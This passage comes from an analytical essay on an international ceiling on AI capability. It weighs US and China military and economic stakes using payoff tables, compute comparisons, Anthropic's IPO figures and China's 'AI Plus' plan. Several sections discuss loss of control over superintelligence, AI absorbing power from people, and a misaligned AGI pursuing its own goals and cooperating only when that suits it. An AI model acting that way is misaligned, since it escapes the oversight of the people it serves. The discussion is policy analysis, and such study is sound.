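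Pimpale's argument relies on AI that does the work of engineers, not on AI that surpasses them, and it doesn't assume better robots. If he is right, neither side would give up much military advantage by accepting a human-level ceiling, but the ceiling would also leave the threat to deterrence in place, which is awkward for its supporters.

The value of destroying only part of a rival's arsenal is a political question. Most academic strategists think destroying 90 percent of it achieves little, since the rest would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and on that view any improvement in finding missiles has some value. An American president who believed this might take larger risks in a crisis, and so might a rival who feared that belief.

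Speed could also change the conclusion. Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. The US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War because the Soviet Union was slow to respond, although the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all. A very rapid advance in AI might create a larger advantage. Rivals would see the United States putting a million new sensors in the ocean, but they might not notice software that got more out of intelligence it already collected.

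Even a real military advantage might not make rivals obey. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Together with South Korea, it has about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but little power to change what North Korea's leaders care about most. Winter-Levy argues that in a nuclear confrontation, the side that cares more about the outcome tends to prevail over the stronger one. This is good evidence about the powers states have had so far, but weaker evidence about a state that could disarm its rival, because no state has ever been able to do that to another major nuclear power.

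### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone. Forethought considers what would happen if AI and robots made growth accelerate as economies got larger. In its simplest case, a country's output follows

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where Y₀ is its starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Larger countries grow faster, so any lead widens. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another and they don't trade. At the moment when the formula gives the larger country infinite output, the smaller one has only doubled. In reality the larger economy would reach some physical limit first, but by then it could produce nearly everything in the world.

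Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow as one economy. The rest of the world could outgrow the United States, which has about a quarter of world output, unless the American share first rose above half. Forethought considers such a rise plausible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable shift would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. One commenter on Forethought's article argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

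Forethought thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology to itself. Its main doubt is that other countries would copy the technology. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might show a German manufacturer how to build advanced robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block profitable sales for years.

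In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated a contest between two economies 4,000 times, with widely varying assumptions. About 20 percent of the runs led back toward equality, and about half produced a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the assumptions. In roughly five eighths of the runs, the assumptions made a lead in AI technology self-reinforcing, which he treats as an intelligence explosion. About 78 percent of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

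If this is right, a research ceiling that both sides obeyed would remove most of the danger that one economy would permanently leave the other behind. The lagging side would also have more time to respond. In runs without an explosion, the model's toughest countermeasures, such as strict chip controls, prevented the hundredfold gap 93 percent of the time even if they began when the leader was already five times as rich, compared with 12 percent in runs with an explosion. Sytsma adds that economic dominance does not mean the power to coerce, since a poorer country with submarines could still refuse to obey.

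### Why much of the military loss cancels out

A cancer drug is as useful to Americans if China has it too, but a better missile is less useful to them if China has one, because its value depends on what the other side has. Adding the military value of superintelligence to its economic value is therefore misleading when estimating what countries would give up under a ceiling.

A simple game shows the difference. Suppose a country gains 10 points from being the only side with superintelligence, and its rival loses 10. Either side loses 3 points by building it, partly because of the greater risk of war. Each cell gives the country's own result first and the rival's second.

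| | Rival keeps the ceiling | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Own side keeps the ceiling | 0, 0 | −10, +7 |
| Own side breaks it | +7, −10 | −3, −3 |

If both rivals build superintelligence, each ends up 3 points worse off than if both had refrained, so the ceiling is a military gain for each side compared with a race. The 7-point loss in the lower left cell applies only if the rival would not build superintelligence too. Neither side can rely on the ceiling holding, however, because each does better by breaking it, whatever the rival does.

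The military gains don't cancel out if one side is ahead. Suppose that when both build, the leader gains 6 points and the rival loses 6. After subtracting a building cost of 3 points each, the leader is 3 points better off than under the ceiling and the rival is 9 points worse off. Pimpale concludes from cases like this that a leading nation has no reason to sign a treaty that helps only the country behind it. Whether the United States or China would have more to lose depends on which is ahead, and in what.

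Cheating is a second problem. If the rival discovered a violation in time, it would build as well, and the cheater would end up with −3 instead of +7. With these numbers, the expected payoff from cheating turns negative only when the chance of discovery exceeds 70 percent. Aschenbrenner doubts that any treaty could hold, because secretly racing ahead would be easy and the prize enormous. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets.

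Advantages over third parties don't cancel either. If superintelligence also gave each side protection worth 4 points against terrorists and smaller hostile states, both would gain 1 point by racing and lose that gain under a ceiling. A third country could also build superintelligence while the two largest powers held back, so both would have reason to enforce the ceiling elsewhere. Tegmark expects them to press other countries to adopt their standards. Fearon thinks they could share an interest in keeping terrorists from getting AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, though its peaceful uses would make this very hard.

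The 3-point penalty for racing is an invented number, but the dangers it represents are real. Governments that feared for their arsenals might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire at the first warning, and each step makes an accidental war more likely. Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a government might attack a rival's AI project if it believed, even wrongly, that a disarming strike was near. By contrast, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the main danger is the long period when nobody knows what rivals have, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. A ceiling without good inspection could prolong that period.

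Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than race or limit AI. Most of those measures would also make a ceiling on AI safer to accept, since a country that can withstand cheating has less to fear from it.

### Who would hold the power?

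All these calculations assume that the country that builds superintelligence can use it. Tegmark denies this in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's proposal that democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI and offer its benefits to countries that support them. Tegmark writes that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but that the contest for AGI is a suicide race, in which both lose if either finishes, because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

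Aguirre's *Control Inversion* generalizes the argument. A tool gives power to whoever holds it, but Aguirre argues that AI increasingly absorbs power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, because people hand over decisions that they can no longer follow or take back. He therefore calls the race "ultimately self-defeating" (quoted in Import AI). He accepts that controlled superintelligence may be possible, using systems whose behavior is mathematically verified and whose abilities grow gradually, but says this would require reversing almost everything developers now do.

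Adding this danger changes the payoffs. Suppose each country would lose 100 points if control were lost, and the chance of that is 10 percent once anyone builds superintelligence. Building alone is then worth −3, compared with 0 if both keep the ceiling, so a country has no reason to cheat while its rival complies. But if the rival has already broken the ceiling, building is worth −13 and holding back is worth −20. Each side should therefore keep the ceiling only if it trusts the other to. A commenter on Tegmark's essay similarly argued that the winning move is agreement, not simply refusing to play. If a second project doubled the danger instead of leaving it unchanged, holding back would be better even when the rival builds, at −20 against −23.

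Aschenbrenner agrees that control could fail, but he concludes that democracies need a large lead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safer, while one only two months ahead would feel forced to continue. An agreed ceiling could give both sides that time if inspectors could verify compliance. Without verification, his argument is strong, but it depends on keeping the lead. He warns that China could steal the leading companies' algorithms or the models themselves.

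Other replies question how likely or how bad a loss of control would be. Another of Tegmark's commenters thought the dispute depends on whether permanent authoritarian rule is a greater danger than uncontrolled AI, and that Amodei considers authoritarian rule much more likely. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that an AI with its own goals would probably cooperate with people or avoid them rather than conquer them. If so, a race would be less deadly, but it still wouldn't provide the military advantage, because a government can't rely on a weapon that cooperates only when that serves the weapon's own goals.

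Tegmark also expects tool AI to make the United States and China richer by a much greater factor than either could gain by taking over the rest of the planet. A country with a quarter of world output could at most quadruple its share by conquest, while growth of 10 percent a year would quadruple its output in about 15 years. This is a good argument against pursuing superintelligence for wealth, but it doesn't answer a government that wants it for protection, because a rich country can still lose a war to a rival that broke the ceiling on AI capability.

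## Would a ceiling cost the United States or China more?

The United States leads China in AI chips and models, while China leads in electricity, factories and robots, so a ceiling on AI capability would affect them differently. Both would give up growth and cures, but if either country gave up a lead, the other would benefit.

### Chips, models and factories

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the AI race into three levels: computing power, the models that companies train with it, and the applications they build on those models. The American lead is largest in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one, and other estimates range from seven to one to ten to one.

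China's largest sites are also much smaller than those in the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the biggest, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling units outside to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. Their central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and the top of the range is only about 12 percent.

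Electricity does not hold China back. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, according to Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. That gap is far smaller than nine to one, so China mainly lacks good chips to put in its data centers.

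American export controls are a large part of the reason China has less computing power for AI. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. AI chips also need fast memory that China struggles to make. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

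China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Chinese companies keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

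China's lead is in the physical economy, where many AI applications will have to work. It produces about 28 percent of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about 17 percent. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024 and about 34,000 in American ones.

American companies invest far more in AI than Chinese companies do. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although this leaves out much of China's state funding. The spending has become important to American growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computers and software made up about 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of its growth in the first half of 2025. The 92 percent figure overstates how much growth depended on this spending, because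 the United States imports much of the equipment and because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom.

Investment adds to economic growth only when it rises from year to year. A ceiling could therefore slow the American economy even if companies kept building data centers at a constant pace, because the boost to growth would disappear. The effect on China's economy would be much smaller.

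### What investors in American AI are paying for

The accounts Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026 show how much its value depends on AI that nobody has built yet. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026)). The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months (ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). The total is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate.

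Investors were willing to pay for this. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). The shares opened 34 percent higher, briefly making the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

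A rough calculation shows how much growth the $1.5 trillion valuation depends on. If Anthropic ends up keeping a quarter of its revenue as profit, its sales then stay level forever, and investors want a return of 8 percent a year, the company is worth its annual profit divided by 0.08.

| Annual sales | Value of the company | Share of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion, the current rate | $213 billion | 14% |
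| Three times as much | $638 billion | 43% |
| Five times as much | $1.06 trillion | 71% |
| Seven times as much | $1.49 trillion | 99% |

Investors are therefore paying for a company at least seven times its present size, or larger if the growth takes years. A ceiling wouldn't rule out all of that growth, because Anthropic could still find more customers for the models it has. Nobody can say how much of the past year's growth came from new customers rather than better models, since both arrived together.

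The human-level and rising ceilings would leave nearly all of the $17 billion legal, because customers paid it for AI that already existed and that doesn't surpass the best people across the board. The research ceiling would exclude only customers who use Claude to do AI research. The tool ceiling would do more damage. In February 2026, Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year out of a total of $14 billion. Other companies also build agents on Claude, so a strict regulator could put well over a sixth of sales in doubt.

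The research ceiling threatens Anthropic's plans more than its current sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic calls that stage "closing the loop" in *When AI builds itself*. But a ceiling would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so the company would give up the faster progress without falling behind them.

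Shareholders would probably lose most from cheaper competitors. Free open-weight models have trailed the best private ones by only four months on average in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the best private models stopped improving, the free ones would soon match them, and Anthropic could no longer charge much more than its rivals. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to rivals with better models, which suggests that its sales already depend on staying ahead. Customers would benefit from lower prices, so much of the shareholders' loss would not be a loss to the American economy.

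### China's plan to put AI everywhere

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI widely than on building the smartest system. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its "AI Plus" guideline, which promotes AI in six areas, including science, industry and government. The targets are for more than 70 percent of these sectors to use AI agents and a new generation of intelligent devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. China is to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst*, 2025).

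The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the targets striking, but they may be easier to reach than they sound, because people who replace an old phone with one that has an AI assistant could count toward them. A separate manufacturing plan is harder to meet in name only. It calls for 1,000 benchmark companies for others to learn from (CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*).

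Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known argument that this kind of spreading decides which country comes out ahead. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that raise productivity in almost every industry. Ding argues that countries gain most from these technologies by spreading them across the whole economy over decades, and that monopolizing the invention matters much less.

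Ding's main examples are races that the inventor or the leader in the newest industries didn't win. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States pulled further ahead economically because it had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. The United States stayed ahead because its universities trained far more people in software and its companies used computers more widely.

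If Ding is right about AI, a ceiling would cost either country less than one would expect from a race for superintelligence, because both could keep spreading the AI they have. Ding has argued that China is much better at innovation than at getting new technology into ordinary firms, so a ceiling would not necessarily favor China. China's "AI Plus" is an attempt to correct this weakness, but it is too early to tell whether it has worked.

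### Why the United States might lose more

A country that is likely to win a race gives up more by canceling it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the only country with superintelligence gains 10 points of security and its rival loses 10. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of getting there first, it gains 6 points on average from the race and China loses 6, before counting the dangers to both. A ceiling would remove both the American gain and the Chinese loss. If the chances were even, the average gain or loss would be zero, so a ceiling would leave neither country worse off.

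America's chances are probably best in the next few years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmakers will still be catching up. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, thinks they will need at least another decade to come close to the best American chips. The same ceiling could therefore cost the United States much less in the late 2030s than it would now.

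A fixed limit would also erase the American lead in models. Once American systems reached it, Chinese systems would probably reach it within about seven months, if the past is a guide. Competition would then move to factories and robots, where China is stronger. Factory robots can often run on small models, so a chip shortage holds back Chinese manufacturing less than AI services.

The United States would also find it harder to cheat. American companies have to publish their spending commitments, while China's biggest data-center tenant does not publish its own. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Satellite images can show how much cooling a building has, but not what its chips are doing.

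### Why China might lose more

The United States would keep its largest advantage, computing power, under any ceiling that doesn't limit the number of chips. Parrack argues that this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months in models. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, the American company could match the Chinese company's research with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

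Even if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) finds that a lack of computing power limits both what China can build and how widely it can use AI. If so, "AI Plus" may fall short for lack of chips, and China's supposed lead in deployment may be limited to factories.

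Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. One is that China pools its computing power while American companies keep competing. If four Chinese companies combined their chips, they would have slightly more than one leading American company. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that China doesn't need to match the American total, only to give one laboratory enough. At the time, the largest American site had roughly 100,000 chips, which China could equal. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so equaling the largest American site has become much harder.

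A ceiling would also close off China's best chance to overcome its disadvantage. A country that is behind gains most from a discovery that changes the terms of competition, such as a way to build much smarter AI with far fewer chips. According to Freedom Frequency, some Chinese researchers believe that combining AI with robotics is a better route to general intelligence than the American approach. They could still pursue it under a ceiling, but only up to the limit.

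China also has more lives at stake. About 11 million people die there each year, compared with about 3 million in the United States. If preventing a tenth of those deaths required superintelligence, a ten-year delay would result in about 11 million additional deaths in China and 3 million in the United States. If both governments put their own people's health first, China's would see the ceiling as the greater loss.

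Anthropic wants the United States to secure its lead before relying on any agreement. In a post about two possible versions of 2028, it argues that tighter export controls would preserve the American advantage and make successful safety talks with China more likely. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition. Its argument also has a practical problem, because China would have less reason to sign a ceiling that locked in the American lead more firmly.

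### Which side each ceiling would hurt more

The tool ceiling would hurt the United States more. Its leading companies sell general-purpose agents, and its extra chips would mostly run them. Narrow AI that inspects parts or guides a robot arm would stay legal, and China has more factories that could use it. China would have to keep people in charge of the agents that "AI Plus" promotes, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't end the program.

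The human-level ceiling would probably also hurt the United States more than China, but by a smaller margin. The United States would lose its lead in AI quality but keep its lead in the number of AI copies it can run. That lead would last only until China's chip shortage ended, because China already has the electricity to run far more copies. Adding a limit on total computing power would help the United States if each country's limit reflected what it has now. An equal limit would hurt the United States badly, since China could keep building long after the United States had to stop.

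The research ceiling would hurt the United States more in the near term, because automated researchers run on chips and the United States has more chips than China. A ban would make human researchers matter more, and China has more of them. The result could be different if the ban also covered AI that designs chips. China needs better chips more than better models, and a broad ban would take away AI that might help its engineers make them sooner.

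Of the four, the rising ceiling is the most likely to hurt China more than the United States. If each developer could pass a threshold once its own safeguards were good enough, American companies could go first because they would have more computing power for the necessary safety research. But if nobody could pass a threshold for a year, Chinese companies would normally have time to reach it too, and the American lead would disappear at each threshold.

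Parrack thinks the United States might lose very little speed by choosing a slower pace. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft, and Parrack regards the American lead as unreliable without that protection. These are good arguments for a short delay, but they apply less to a ceiling that lasts for decades, because China might solve its chip problem in that time.

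### Countries that would have no say

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people and a little over 40 percent of its output. If a ceiling reduced output by the same proportion everywhere, other countries would bear more than half the loss. If it delayed a cure, about four in five of the resulting deaths would occur in other countries, and probably more, because poorer countries have higher death rates from many treatable diseases.

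Most third countries have no lead in AI to give up under a ceiling. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that American and Chinese companies are far ahead of everyone else, and it criticizes the zero-sum view of the race, in which whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. A ceiling would protect third countries from domination by the winner, and they could not have expected to win the race themselves.

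Taiwan and the Netherlands would lose business if a ceiling reduced demand for computing power. Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips, and the machines needed to make them come from a single Dutch company, ASML. The loss would depend on whether the treaty limited only capability, which would let companies keep buying chips to run more copies of their models, or also limited total computing power.

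For many other countries, access would matter more than the height of the ceiling. Free models only four months behind the best give their companies and universities an alternative to buying AI from the United States, if they have the chips to run the models. Governments enforcing a ceiling might want to ban such releases, since anyone can modify a downloaded model and nobody can recall it. A hospital in Kenya or a small manufacturer in Vietnam could then lose access to AI that the ceiling allows.
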